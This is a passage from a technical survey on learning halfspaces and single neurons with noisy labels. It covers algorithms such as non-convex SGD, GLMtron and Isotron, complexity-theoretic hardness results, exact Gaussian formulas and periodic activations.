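3. Test the whole list on new examples, and output the vector with the fewest errors.

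The last step works even though Massart noise can give the worse of two rules the lower noisy error. If a rule disagrees with the target on a share D of the inputs, its noisy error exceeds the target's by at least (1 − 2η)D and at most D. So if the list contains a vector with D ≤ ε(1 − 2η), the chosen vector disagrees with the target on a share of at most order ε.

The tail radius enters through the width h, as described earlier. The number of SGD steps grows like d/h⁴, because the noise in the gradient is of order d/h² and the gradient can change at a rate of order 1/h². With the other factors included, the algorithm needs

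(U/R)¹² · t(ε/2)⁸/(1 − 2η)¹⁰ · d/ε⁴

examples, up to constants and a factor log(1/δ). If all we know about the tails is that the variance is 1, t(ε/2) can be as large as 2/√ε, and the total grows like d/ε⁸.

Diakonikolas and colleagues note that the linear dependence on d is the best possible. They also think 1/ε⁴ is probably the limit for this approach, given known lower bounds on how fast stochastic gradient methods can find stationary points. The other factors are enormous. For a Gaussian, (U/R)¹² is at least 1.5 × 10¹², and with η = 0.4 the noise factor is almost 10 million. The algorithm is simple enough to use in practice, but the theorem is little help in estimating how many examples it would actually need.

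### Stronger noise

The same loss works under adversarial label noise if the slab is not too narrow. Flipping an input's label reverses its contribution to the gradient, and if the slab contains less than an OPT fraction of the data, an adversary can flip every label in it. *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* therefore keeps the width at least proportional to OPT. The resulting angle between the learned and target weight vectors is of order OPT, and the error is at most C·OPT + ε.

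No convex loss can match this. The same paper constructs Gaussian data on which every convex loss leads to an error of at least order OPT·√log(1/OPT), because flipped labels far from the origin have too much influence. If the planar density can fall as slowly as 1/r^(2+k), with k > 2, the error with a convex loss can be of order OPT^(1−1/k). For k = 5 and OPT = 0.01%, that is about six times OPT, up to constants. The non-convex loss achieves an error of order OPT in both cases.

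The narrow slab fails under Tsybakov noise for a different reason. The flipping probability may approach ½ throughout the region where w and w* disagree, and get closer as the slab narrows, so the helpful inputs have less effect. The two algorithms for this noise instead search for a weighting T(x) ≥ 0 that makes the average of T(x)·y·(w·x) negative. That average is never negative for w*, so finding such a weighting proves that w is wrong. One always exists for a wrong w, since T can put all its weight on the wedges of disagreement. Diakonikolas and colleagues first searched among squares of polynomials, which was slow. The polynomial-time algorithm uses much simpler weightings with only about d parameters.

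Diakonikolas and colleagues also extend their Massart theorem to noise rates η(x) ≤ ½ − c|w*·x|, which may approach ½ near the target's boundary. The printed proof appears to be mistaken in assuming that the helpful inputs are at least R/6 from that boundary, because they lie only about Rθ away when the angle θ between w and w* is small. For Gaussian inputs, the pull towards the target is about 0.8c·sin θ, which vanishes as w approaches w*, but the lemma bounds it below by a positive constant. The guarantee probably remains polynomial, though with a different power of ε.

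### What goes wrong without the density bounds

*Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2019) proves that minimising a convex loss can fail badly when the inputs are unrestricted. For every decreasing convex loss, it constructs a distribution on two points in the unit disc for which the minimiser misclassifies a fraction min{η/(8γ), ½} of the data, even though the target has margin γ.

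Such a failure can occur even without noise. Suppose half the data lie at (0, −0.2) with label −1 and half at (0.5, −0.27) with label +1. The halfspace x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 classifies both points correctly. But among all w of length at most 1, the logistic loss is smallest at a vector close to (1, 0) with a slightly negative second coordinate, which gives both points the label +1. The second point lies farther out in the direction (1, 0), and compared with a w that classifies both points correctly, this vector lowers the loss on the second point by more than it raises the loss on the first.

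Diakonikolas and colleagues cite this construction to explain why their method needs assumptions, although the theorem covers only convex losses. A simpler argument works for the ramp. When the data consist of two points, a narrow slab around most hyperplanes contains neither point, so the gradient is zero even if w misclassifies half the data.

A smooth density does not rule this out. For example, the coordinates could be independent and each uniform on the two intervals where 0.5 ≤ |x_i| ≤ 1.427. These inputs are isotropic and bounded, and they satisfy the upper density bound, but none lie near the hyperplane x₁ = 0. If the target is (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and the slab's half-width is below 0.5, the gradient at w = e₁ is zero even though w misclassifies a quarter of the inputs. The algorithm as printed starts at e₁, so it would never move with the ramp and would hardly move with a narrow logistic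 curve.

### Which distributions qualify

The table lists several families, all scaled to be isotropic.

| Inputs | Upper density bound | Lower density bound | Tail radius t(ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.159 | holds for every R | √(2 log(1/ε)) |
| Log-concave | universal constant | holds for R = 1/9 | order log(1/ε) |
| s-concave, s ≥ −1/(2d + 3) | universal constant | holds for R = 0.065 | order ε^(−1/6) if d ≥ 3 |
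| Sphere of radius √d, d ≥ 4 | at most 0.159 | at least 0.079 within R = 1 | at most 2√log(1/ε) |
| Independent coordinates with density at most K | 2K² | may fail | at most √(2/ε) |
| Annulus | 0.133 | fails | at most 1.79 |
| Corners of the cube | fails | fails | order √log(1/ε) |

Isotropic log-concave distributions satisfy the three conditions because their projections onto planes are also isotropic and log-concave, so facts about two-dimensional log-concave densities apply whatever the dimension of x. The constants that cover the whole class are very pessimistic. Diakonikolas and colleagues take the projected density to be at least 2⁻¹² within distance 1/9 of the origin and at most about 356,000 everywhere, which makes (U/R)¹² about 10⁷⁸. Specific examples have far better constants. For instance, the joint density of two independent shifted exponential variables is at most 1 everywhere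 and at least 0.033 within distance 1 of the origin.

The s-concave families include distributions with heavier tails. Their planar projections are s′-concave with s′ at least −1/7, which keeps the constants independent of d. Balcan and Zhang had already proved that, under these distributions, two halfspaces at an angle θ disagree with probability at least a constant times θ, where the constant may depend on s and d. Student-t distributions outside the range of s still qualify as well-behaved if their variance is finite. A Cauchy distribution has no finite variance, so it can't be rescaled to be isotropic.

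Because the definition concerns projections, it can apply to uniform inputs on a sphere, which have no density in the full space. Their projection onto any plane is uniform on a disc in four dimensions and approaches a Gaussian as the dimension grows. The upper bound fails only in two and three dimensions.

For independent coordinates, the upper bound follows from a theorem in *Small ball probabilities for linear images of high dimensional distributions* (Rudelson and Vershynin, 2014). If each coordinate has density at most K, the projection onto any k-dimensional subspace has density at most (CK)^k, where C depends on neither k nor the number of coordinates. The best constant for projections onto a line is C = √2. *Delocalization of eigenvectors of random matrices. Lecture notes* (2017) explains that √2 also works in higher dimensions, so the density of a projection onto a plane is at most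 2K².

The uniform distribution on the solid cube [−√3, √3]^d attains both values. Each coordinate has density 0.289. For v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2, the density of v·x at zero is √2 times that, or 0.408. In the plane spanned by v and (e₃ − e₄)/√2, the density reaches 0.167. Adding more coordinates does not increase either maximum. The theorem's assumptions do not imply a lower bound on the density, as the coordinates with a gap around zero show.

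Distributions on the cube's corners, distributions on a proper subspace, and finite samples all fail because some of their planar projections have no density. Moving a tenth of a Gaussian's mass onto a hyperplane violates only the upper bound. The condition excludes all of these distributions outright.

Other distributions satisfy the definition, but with a U so large that the guarantee is useless, because the theorem's sample size contains the twelfth power of U. Suppose the inputs form two equal Gaussian clusters centred on opposite sides of the origin along e₁, with standard deviation 0.3 in that direction and 1 in every other. Isotropy puts the centres at ±0.954. In the plane of e₁ and e₂, the density at the origin is 0.0034, so U must be at least 296. If the standard deviation along e₁ is 0.1 instead, the density at the origin is 5 × 10⁻²², and U exceeds 10²¹. Such clusters are common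 in classification data, where they often make the problem easier.

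## Learning with no assumption on the inputs

Whether a learner needs conditions on the inputs depends mainly on the labels. If the labels follow a neuron exactly, or with random errors that average to zero at every input, a simple algorithm predicts well on any bounded inputs, including inputs that lie on the corners of a cube or in a subspace. If an adversary can corrupt even a small share of the labels, there is strong evidence that no fast algorithm achieves C·OPT + ε on all bounded inputs.

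### GLMtron

Kakade, Kanade and colleagues call the simple algorithm GLMtron in *Efficient Learning of Generalized Linear and Single Index Models with Isotonic Regression* (2011). They assume that inputs have length at most 1, that labels lie between 0 and 1, and that E[y | x] = σ(w*·x) for a target w* of length at most W. The labels can be very noisy. In logistic regression, for example, each label is 1 with probability σ(w*·x) and 0 otherwise. The activation σ must be non-decreasing and 1-Lipschitz, meaning |σ(a) − σ(b)| ≤ |a − b|. The ReLU and the sigmoid both qualify.

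GLMtron starts at w = 0 and repeats the update

w_{t+1} = w_t + (1/m) Σ (y_i − σ(w_t·x_i)) x_i,

where the sum runs over all m examples. This is a gradient step for the square loss with the factor σ′(w_t·x_i) left out, so an input still moves w when the ReLU is inactive on it. On the signed basis vectors that defeat gradient descent, GLMtron would keep pushing a stuck weight in the right direction until the neuron became active.

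Suppose first that the labels contain no noise. Expanding the square gives

‖w_t − w*‖² − ‖w_{t+1} − w*‖² = (2/m) Σ (σ(w*·x_i) − σ(w_t·x_i))(w*·x_i − w_t·x_i) − ‖w_{t+1} − w_t‖².

Let G_t be the average of (σ(w*·x_i) − σ(w_t·x_i))² over the sample. Because σ never decreases and is 1-Lipschitz, each product in the sum is at least the square of its first factor, so the first term is at least 2G_t. The last term is at most G_t because inputs have length at most 1. So each step reduces the squared distance to w* by at least G_t. The squared distance starts at W² or less and cannot be negative, so at least one of the first T steps has G_t ≤ W²/T. With W = 1, 100 steps are enough to reach an error of 0.01.

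This argument holds wherever the inputs lie, but it guarantees only good predictions, whereas the theorem by Yehudai and Shamir guarantees that w converges to w*. No algorithm could guarantee this convergence on data confined to a subspace.

The noise is measured by η, the length of the average of (y_i − σ(w*·x_i))x_i. Errors with mean zero largely cancel, so η is typically at most 1/(2√m) for m examples. Kakade and colleagues prove that, with noise, each step reduces the squared distance by at least G_t − 5Wη. As long as G_t exceeds 6Wη, the reduction is at least Wη, which can happen at most W/η times. With W = 1 and 10,000 examples, η is about 0.005, so some w_t among the first 200 or so has an error of at most 0.03. The bound does not depend on the dimension. The learner cannot calculate G_t, but it can test every w_t on fresh examples and keep the best.

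GLMtron is also gradient descent on the loss E[S(w·x) − y·(w·x)], where S has derivative σ. This loss is convex because σ never decreases, and its gradient is zero at w* when E[y | x] = σ(w*·x).

### Isotron

Kalai and Sastry's 2009 Isotron algorithm also works when σ is unknown. At each step it sorts the examples by w_t·x_i and finds the non-decreasing function that best fits their labels by repeatedly averaging neighbouring values that are in the wrong order. For example, the labels 0, 1, 0, 1 become 0, ½, ½, 1. Isotron then makes GLMtron's update with the fitted function in place of σ.

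The fitted function can have jumps, and the original proof needs a fresh sample at every step. Kakade and colleagues also require the fit to be 1-Lipschitz, which lets their version, L-Isotron, reuse the same sample at every step. Not knowing σ worsens the error bound, which shrinks like 1/m^(1/4) instead of 1/√m. With 10,000 examples, the bound is of order 0.1 instead of 0.01.

In one of their experiments, a third of the inputs lie on the hyperplane perpendicular to the target, so a slab bound fails badly. The labels of these inputs are fair coin tosses. L-Isotron's squared error is 0.338 times the variance of the labels, close to the 0.333 that the coin tosses make unavoidable. Isotron's error is 0.526, because it uses irrelevant coordinates to fit individual tosses. On five real data sets, the two algorithms perform almost equally well.

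### Corrupted labels and long weight vectors

The calculation for GLMtron requires only that η be small, so it also limits the damage an adversary can do. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, η is at most √OPT, apart from sampling error, which gives an error bound of order W√OPT on any inputs of length at most 1. If OPT is one in a million, the bound of 6Wη is 0.006 for W = 1, but for W = 1,000 it is 6, which is useless for labels between 0 and 1.

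Other algorithms get closer to OPT, again if the weights are short. *Hardness of Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2017 algorithm that reaches OPT + ε for a ReLU with inputs on the unit sphere and a weight vector of length at most 1. Its running time is polynomial in d but exponential in a power of 1/ε. Kakade and colleagues describe a similar method whose running time grows faster than any power of W.

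The hardness results below allow W to grow like a power of the dimension. Even then, polynomially many examples contain enough information to find a good neuron, so the obstacle is computation.

### When the output must be a neuron

The oldest hardness results are for proper learners, which must output a member of the class they are compared against. Diakonikolas and colleagues credit Šíma (2002) and Manurangsi and Reichman (2018) with proving that it is NP-hard to find a neuron whose square loss is within a constant factor of the best neuron's.

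The NP-hardness of fitting a given list of examples carries over to learning. A learner that works for every distribution must work for the one that gives each example on the list equal probability, and the weights it outputs then solve the fitting problem. A fast proper learner would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, and hardly any complexity theorist expects such algorithms to exist.

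Halfspaces are at least as hard to learn. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (Daniely, 2015) describes a theorem by Feldman, Gopalan, Khot and Ponnuswami, which assumes that NP-hard problems cannot be solved in quasi-polynomial time (time n^(log n), for example). Under this assumption, no efficient algorithm can distinguish samples that some halfspace fits almost perfectly from samples on which every halfspace does little better than guessing.

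These theorems still allow for a learner that outputs a polynomial or a large network and predicts as well as the best neuron. Ruling out such a learner by NP-hardness seems hopeless, because Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed in 2008 that a standard proof of this kind would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes above NP. Hardness results for learners with unrestricted output therefore rest on other assumptions or apply only to certain kinds of algorithm.

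### Hardness for any output

The argument by Diakonikolas and colleagues has three premises. For a ReLU and labels of 0 and 1, they are as follows:

1. If the labels are fair coin tosses, independent of x, no rule has a square loss below ¼ on new inputs, however complicated the rule is.
2. If some neuron has a loss of 0.01, a learner that guarantees 10·OPT + ε achieves about 0.1. Measuring the loss of its output therefore reveals whether the labels nearly follow a neuron or are random.
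3. There are labels that nearly follow a neuron but that no fast algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses.

The third premise needs a construction, which in its simplest form takes x uniform on {−1, 1}^n and sets the label to 1 if the product of K secret coordinates is 1, and to 0 otherwise. This rule is called a parity. Knowing any K − 1 of the secret coordinates gives no information about the label. Kearns proved in 1993 that a statistical query (SQ) algorithm, which sees the data only through approximate averages, needs either about n^(cK) queries or averages accurate to about n^(−cK) to detect a parity, for some constant c > 0.

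A parity is not a neuron in x, but it becomes one if we add products of coordinates to the input. For K = 2, the label is ½ + ½x₁x₂, which is linear in the product x₁x₂. Adding all products of up to K coordinates would work for any K, but the input would then have about N = n^K coordinates. The lower bound of n^(cK) queries would then be only N^c, which is polynomial in N.

To shorten the list, Diakonikolas and colleagues use the fact that a parity depends only on the sum s of the secret coordinates, which is usually small. For K = 100, s lies between −40 and 40 on all but about 3 in 100,000 inputs. Some polynomial of degree 44 in s equals the label at every possible sum in that range and is zero or negative everywhere outside it. Applying a ReLU to this polynomial turns the negative values into zeros and gives a neuron with a very small loss. The neuron's inputs are products of at most 44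 coordinates, and its weights are the polynomial's coefficients.

For general K, the degree is of order K^(3/4), so the number of queries needed is N raised to a power of order K^(1/4). If K grows like log n, that number exceeds every fixed power of N, while the neuron's loss stays below any constant we choose.

The theorem covers every non-constant activation that levels off on at least one side, including the ReLU, the sigmoid and tanh. It does not cover the leaky ReLU, which levels off on neither side. Diakonikolas and colleagues leave open which of the remaining activations are hard to learn. One of them, the identity function, is easy because learning it is linear regression.

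### From statistical queries to all algorithms

The construction above is not hard for every algorithm. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving linear equations, quickly finds a noiseless parity, but SQ algorithms cannot implement it. To cover all algorithms, the second theorem starts from a problem that already contains noise.

In that problem, called K-XOR, n hidden variables take the values ±1, and each constraint specifies the product of K of them, possibly with some signs reversed. In a random list with many constraints, every assignment satisfies only about half of them. The task is to distinguish such a list from one in which some assignment satisfies a fraction 1 − η of the constraints, where η is fixed below ½. The assumption is that, for some constant b and every large K, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this with n^(b√K·log K) constraints. The best algorithms that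 Diakonikolas and colleagues cite need about n^(K/2) constraints, which is far more when K is large.

Each constraint becomes an example in a learning problem. The input encodes which variables appear in the constraint, the label is the required product, and the hidden assignment determines the weights. The same polynomial trick then produces a neuron. The learner does not have time to read all the examples, so it cannot memorise the labels.

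η may be large, and the argument would then rule out only guarantees with a small constant C. To address this, Diakonikolas and colleagues, following Daniely, group the constraints and take the majority within each group. If a quarter of the constraints fail at random, the majority in a group of 15 is wrong only 1.7% of the time. Large enough groups make OPT as small as we like, so the theorem rules out a guarantee of C·OPT + ε for every constant C.

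Daniely had already proved the corresponding result for halfspaces. Even if the best halfspace has an error of 0.1% and all inputs are corners of a cube, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee an error below ½ − 1/n^c, for any c, so none is guaranteed to do much better than guessing. Assuming that most inputs are some distance from the target's boundary does not help if that distance may shrink like a power of 1/n. On well-behaved inputs, by contrast, the non-convex method described earlier achieves an error of order OPT.

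Restricting the noise is not enough either. *SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Single Neurons with Massart Noise* (2022) considers a version of Massart noise for real-valued labels, with inputs on {0, 1}^M. It shows that even when the best neuron's loss shrinks faster than any power of 1/log M, no efficient SQ algorithm can guarantee a loss below a certain power of 1/log M.

### Which conditions the hard inputs violate

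The hard inputs for the SQ theorem are coin tosses x₁, …, x_n and all their products up to some degree D. If we list each product once, these coordinates are uncorrelated and have mean square 1, so by this measure the data look evenly spread in every direction.

But the product (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)⋯(1 + x_D), when multiplied out, is also a weighted sum of the coordinates, and it is zero unless the first D tosses all equal 1. For D = 10, a single hyperplane therefore contains 99.9% of the data. If v is the unit vector in the direction of the weights, v·x equals 32 on the remaining 0.1%, the largest value that a mean square of 1 allows on that fraction of the data. As D grows, no slab bound, small-ball condition or fourth-moment bound can hold with fixed constants. The lower density bound also fails because the points are discrete.

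Every distribution on the corners of the cube {−1, 1}ᵈ violates the anti-concentration condition used for halfspaces. Each corner satisfies either x₁ = x₂ or x₁ = −x₂, so one of these two hyperplanes contains at least half the data.

Any hard distribution must violate at least one of these conditions. Otherwise the algorithms for well-behaved inputs, or Wang and colleagues' method for neurons, would achieve error within a constant factor of OPT. But a distribution can violate all the conditions and still be easy to learn from. For example, if all inputs lie on one line through the origin, the learner only has to solve a one-dimensional problem.

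### Do the complexity assumptions still hold?

Several assumptions of this kind were challenged in 2026. The most prominent was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of three-variable clauses. Under ETH, solving 3-SAT with n variables takes time at least 2^(cn) for some c > 0. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow's post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes an OpenAI algorithm that refutes ETH with a running time of about 2^(n·log log n/√log n).

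Lower bounds that assume ETH are no longer supported, although Fortnow points out that they may still be true. The new algorithm has no practical use so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that the algorithm amounts to an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. None of the learning results above assume ETH.

| Result | Assumption | Standing in December 2026 |
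|---|---|---|
| No C·OPT + ε for neurons, if the output must be a neuron | NP-hard problems have no fast randomised algorithm | Open |
| No C·OPT + ε for neurons or halfspaces, with any output | Noisy K-XOR is hard | Unaffected by the refutation of ETH |
| The same, for SQ algorithms | None | Proved |
| No OPT + ε for halfspaces, with any output | A lattice cryptosystem is secure, or noisy parities are hard to learn | The 2026 lattice algorithms do not refute the lattice assumption |

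P versus NP was still open in early December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), so NP-hardness is still evidence that a problem has no efficient algorithm.

The K-XOR assumption rules out only polynomial-time algorithms, so an algorithm with a running time just below 2^n would not contradict it. The same is true of the assumption that random K-SAT formulas are hard to refute, which Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz used to derive an earlier, weaker result for halfspaces.

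Large families of algorithms, including SQ algorithms and the strongest standard convex relaxations, provably fail on K-XOR with noticeably fewer than n^(K/2) constraints. Håstad also proved that a worst-case version of the problem is NP-hard. These results are good but not conclusive evidence that K-XOR is hard. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz had based similar results on a broader assumption about random constraints, which Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer refuted about a year later. The SQ lower bounds are safer because they need no assumption, but they do not apply to methods like Gaussian elimination.

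One example of a lattice problem is finding the shortest nonzero vector in a regular grid of points in high dimensions. Daniely notes that if the Ajtai–Dwork cryptosystem, which relies on a lattice problem, is secure, then no fast learner reaches OPT + ε for halfspaces. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* also uses a lattice problem to show hardness, for neurons with a cosine activation.

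Two results from 2026 concern a related problem, learning with errors (LWE), in which the task is to solve noisy linear equations in integers modulo q. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm that solves certain cases in time 2^(c·n/log log n), only slightly less than exponential. In November, Anthropic announced a much faster quantum algorithm for structured versions of LWE. Aaronson (2026) describes its running time as quasi-polynomial, with constants that make it impractical, in *Now It Can Be Told*. Ryan (2026) writes that it does not break lattice-based cryptography, in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. Neither algorithm runs in polynomial time, so neither refutes the assumptions behind the learning results.

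### Are the hard distributions too artificial?

One could object that these theorems have little bearing on learning from images or medical records, because such data are not produced by tossing coins, multiplying the results in every combination and hiding a parity in the labels.

Adding a little noise to the inputs does not remove the hardness, however. In Daniely's version with a margin, the target satisfies |w·x| ≥ 1 on nearly all inputs, and the absolute values of its weights sum to at most a power of n. If we add Gaussian noise to every coordinate, with standard deviation one tenth of the reciprocal of that power, the sign of w·x almost never changes. A fast learner for the noisy inputs would therefore also solve the original problem, because we can add the noise ourselves. The noisy inputs have a smooth density and satisfy a slab bound with U at most a power of n, but in the plane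 of the first two coordinates, their density near the origin is still almost zero. Smoothness and an upper density bound that grows with n are thus not enough to remove the hardness.

The main reply is that a distribution-free theorem must cover every distribution, including artificial ones. Papers such as *Learning a Single Neuron Robustly to Distributional Shifts and Adversarial Label Noise* (2024) therefore still cite hardness as a reason to restrict the inputs.

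If labels can be corrupted and weight vectors can have large norm, a theorem has to assume something about the inputs. But the hard examples do not show that density and tail conditions are the right assumption, or that ordinary data sets that violate them are difficult to learn from.

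## Gaussian inputs: what exact formulas add

Many theorems fix the input distribution completely, usually as the standard Gaussian, whose coordinates are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. This distribution satisfies all the density and tail conditions with good constants, and it also gives exact formulas for averages that those conditions only bound.

Only some of these calculations carry over to other log-concave inputs. A useful test case is the uniform distribution on an equilateral triangle centred on the origin, with a horizontal base and sides of length √24 (about 4.9). It is isotropic and log-concave.

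### Independence in perpendicular directions

Rotating a Gaussian does not change it, and its projections onto perpendicular directions are independent. Let w and w* be unit vectors at an angle θ, and write w* = cos θ · w + sin θ · v, with v a unit vector perpendicular to w. Knowing w·x then gives no information about v·x, so

E[g(w·x) · (v·x)] = 0

for any function g with finite variance.

Log-concavity is no substitute for this. On the triangle, x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, but the average of x₂ given x₁ falls from 0.71 at x₁ = 0 to −1.41 at the two lower corners, so E[ReLU(x₁) · x₂] is −0.144 instead of zero.

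### The average product of two ReLUs

For a Gaussian, the loss between two ReLU neurons has an exact formula. The only difficult part is the average of ReLU(w·x) · ReLU(w*·x), which depends on the projection of x onto the plane of w and w*. Take polar coordinates there, with w at angle 0 and w* at angle θ. The density is e^(−r²/2)/(2π), and both neurons are active when the polar angle φ lies between θ − π/2 and π/2. For unit vectors, the average is therefore

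(1/2π) · ∫ r³e^(−r²/2) dr · ∫ cos φ · cos(φ − θ) dφ.

The first integral is 2. The second is ½(sin θ + (π − θ)cos θ), because cos φ · cos(φ − θ) = ½(cos θ + cos(2φ − θ)). Restoring the lengths gives

E[ReLU(w·x) · ReLU(w*·x)] = (‖w‖‖w*‖/2π) · (sin θ + (π − θ)cos θ).

With noiseless labels, the loss is then

F(w) = ¼‖w‖² + ¼‖w*‖² − (‖w‖‖w*‖/2π) · (sin θ + (π − θ)cos θ).

For unit vectors it is 0.060 at 30 degrees, 0.341 at 90 degrees and 0.5 at 180 degrees. Differentiating gives the gradient,

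∇F(w) = ½w − (1/2π) · (‖w*‖ sin θ · w/‖w‖ + (π − θ)w*).

This formula gives the exact value of 0.295 in the earlier comparison with the lower density bound.

The derivation relies on rotational symmetry more than on the Gaussian itself. The distance r enters only through its mean square, so the formula holds for every isotropic distribution whose planar projections are rotationally symmetric, including a rescaled Student-t. For other log-concave inputs, the average also depends on the directions of w and w*, not just the angle between them. Under the uniform distribution on the solid cube, it is 0.188 for e₁ and e₂ but 0.125 for (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and (e₁ − e₂)/√2, although both pairs are at right angles, where the Gaussian value is 0.159. For log-concave inputs, density and tail bounds still keep the loss between two constant multiples of ‖w − w*‖², as long as θ stays away from 180 degrees.

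### Hermite polynomials

For other activations, the usual tool is an expansion in Hermite polynomials. The first four, scaled to mean square 1, are

1, z, (z² − 1)/√2 and (z³ − 3z)/√6.

If z is a standard normal variable, any two of them are uncorrelated, and every function f with finite variance is a weighted sum of them, with coefficients f_i = E[f(z)H_i(z)]. For unit vectors at an angle θ, E[H_i(w·x)H_j(w*·x)] is cosⁱθ if i = j and zero otherwise. It follows that

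E[f(w·x) · g(w*·x)] = Σ f_i g_i cosⁱθ,

which turns a d-dimensional average into a power series in cos θ. For two ReLUs the series begins

0.159 + 0.25 cos θ + 0.080 cos²θ + 0.007 cos⁴θ,

and agrees with the closed form above. At θ = 0 the total is 0.5, and the first three terms supply 0.489 of it.

Any single projection with finite moments has its own orthogonal polynomials, but the Gaussian relation between polynomials in different directions does not hold for other distributions. On the triangle, for example, E[x₁² · x₂] is −0.57, so a quadratic function in one direction correlates with a linear function in a perpendicular one. Low-degree polynomials can still approximate halfspaces and neurons under log-concave inputs, which is enough for some algorithms.

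### Smoothing and Stein's lemma

Suppose we replace x by ρx + √(1 − ρ²)·z, where z is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ lies between 0 and 1. If x is a standard Gaussian, so is the result. A function f of one projection becomes, on average over the noise,

T_ρf(t) = E[f(ρt + √(1 − ρ²)·z)],

where z is now a single normal variable. This operation multiplies the i-th Hermite coefficient by ρⁱ, so it mainly removes fine detail. Adding Gaussian noise to log-concave inputs also gives log-concave inputs, but with a different distribution. The triangle, for instance, loses its sharp corners, and these identities no longer hold.

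Smoothing combines well with Stein's lemma, E[σ(z)z] = E[σ′(z)], which follows from integration by parts because the derivative of the Gaussian density is −z times the density. Applied to w* = cos θ · w + sin θ · v, the lemma gives

E[σ(w*·x) · (v·x) | w·x = t] = sin θ · T_{cos θ}σ′(t).

If σ never decreases, the right side is never negative. Noiseless labels therefore indicate which way to turn w, whatever the value of w·x.

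### Reaching OPT + ε

Even with these formulas, reaching OPT + ε for a ReLU appears to take too long when labels are adversarial. As evidence, Zarifis, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robustly Learning Monotone Generalized Linear Models via Data Augmentation*, cite three papers on SQ algorithms and one that uses a cryptographic assumption.

The Hermite expansion explains the SQ evidence. For example, given a hidden unit vector v, the label could be +1 if |v·x| lies between 0.51 and 1.59, and −1 otherwise. These thresholds make the label uncorrelated with 1 and with (v·x)², and symmetry makes it uncorrelated with odd powers of v·x. It is therefore uncorrelated with every polynomial in x of degree at most 3. But it is slightly correlated with a neuron, so the ReLU neuron with weights 0.156v has an average squared error of 0.988, compared with 1 for always predicting zero.

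A learner that guarantees OPT + 0.01 must beat zero here, so it must learn something about v. Because the label takes only two values, an SQ algorithm receives only averages of the form E[b(x)y]. For two possible hidden directions u and v, the correlation between their labels is at most (u·v)⁴. In 100 dimensions u·v is typically about 0.1, so this bound is about 0.0001. With so many nearly uncorrelated labellings, a single query can correlate noticeably with only a few, and its answer is close to zero for most hidden directions.

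With more bands, labels can be uncorrelated with all polynomials of degree below k, while the best neuron's advantage over always predicting zero shrinks only like a power of 1/k, so k can grow like a power of 1/ε. An SQ algorithm then needs about d^(ck) queries, for some constant c, or correspondingly accurate answers to its queries, which gives a lower bound of d^poly(1/ε).

Polynomial regression has a running time of the same form. It fits a polynomial of degree k in all coordinates to the labels, without searching for a neuron. The best degree-k approximation to a ReLU has a mean squared error of about 0.042/k^1.5. With OPT = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, a degree of about 30 is enough, but in 100 dimensions such a polynomial has around 10³⁰ coefficients.

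None of this rules out a guarantee of C·OPT + ε. In the example OPT is 0.988, so a learner can meet the guarantee with C = 2 by outputting zero.

### Periodic activations

The activation can also defeat a learner when the labels are exact. Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, studies the target cos(2πw*·x). Under Gaussian inputs, E[cos(a·x)] = e^(−‖a‖²/2). If w and w* are both longer than 1, the average squared difference between cos(2πw·x) and cos(2πw*·x) is therefore almost exactly

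1 − e^(−2π²‖w − w*‖²) − e^(−2π²‖w + w*‖²).

The loss is only 0.007 below 1 at distance ½ from w*, and only 3 × 10⁻⁹ below 1 at distance 1. For w* = (2, 2), Shamir finds three points where the gradient is zero: a maximum at the origin and the two correct answers, w* and −w*. The loss has no false minimum where gradient descent could get stuck, but it is nearly flat almost everywhere. In high dimensions, a random starting point is very likely to land in this flat region.

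Training a larger model does not help. Shamir's theorem on uninformative gradients applies to any differentiable model, including networks of any size, and to any periodic activation of bounded variation, provided that w* has a large norm. The inputs may come from a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians, and a similar bound holds for other smooth densities. Shamir concludes that no assumption on the inputs alone can explain why gradient methods succeed. He also shows, under a complexity assumption, that a nice target alone is not enough.

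The squared Hermite coefficients of the activation cos(2πγz), where γ is the frequency, are the even-numbered terms of a Poisson distribution with mean 4π²γ². With γ = 20, nearly all of the function's squared norm comes from terms of degree around 16,000. By contrast, a non-decreasing activation σ has a positive degree-one coefficient, E[σ′(z)], unless it is constant.

*On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* extends the difficulty from gradient methods to all polynomial-time algorithms. It takes γ of at least 2√d and lets an adversary change each label by up to β. The outcome depends on β:

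- If β is a small constant, about d·log(γ/β) examples contain enough information, but the known algorithm takes exponential time.
- If β shrinks like a power of 1/d, no polynomial-time algorithm does noticeably better than a constant prediction, assuming that finding approximately shortest vectors in lattices is hard even for quantum computers.
- If β is below roughly e^(−d³), a polynomial-time algorithm recovers the neuron from d + 1 examples.

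The last algorithm works because each label determines γw*·x up to its sign and an unknown integer. With d + 1 inputs in d dimensions, one input is a linear combination of the others, which gives an equation with unknown integer coefficients. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász lattice algorithm finds these integers, and solving a linear system then gives w*. The method needs many digits of precision, so it fails when there is enough noise.

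SQ lower bounds apply to this problem even without noise, so this algorithm gets around them, as Gaussian elimination does for parities.

### Any known monotone activation

For monotone activations and Gaussian inputs, Zarifis and colleagues obtain error C·OPT + ε, where the constant C does not depend on the activation. Earlier theorems for well-behaved inputs have a C that grows with b/a, where a and b are lower and upper bounds on the activation's slope on positive inputs. Because they require a to be positive, they do not cover activations that are flat over part of that range.

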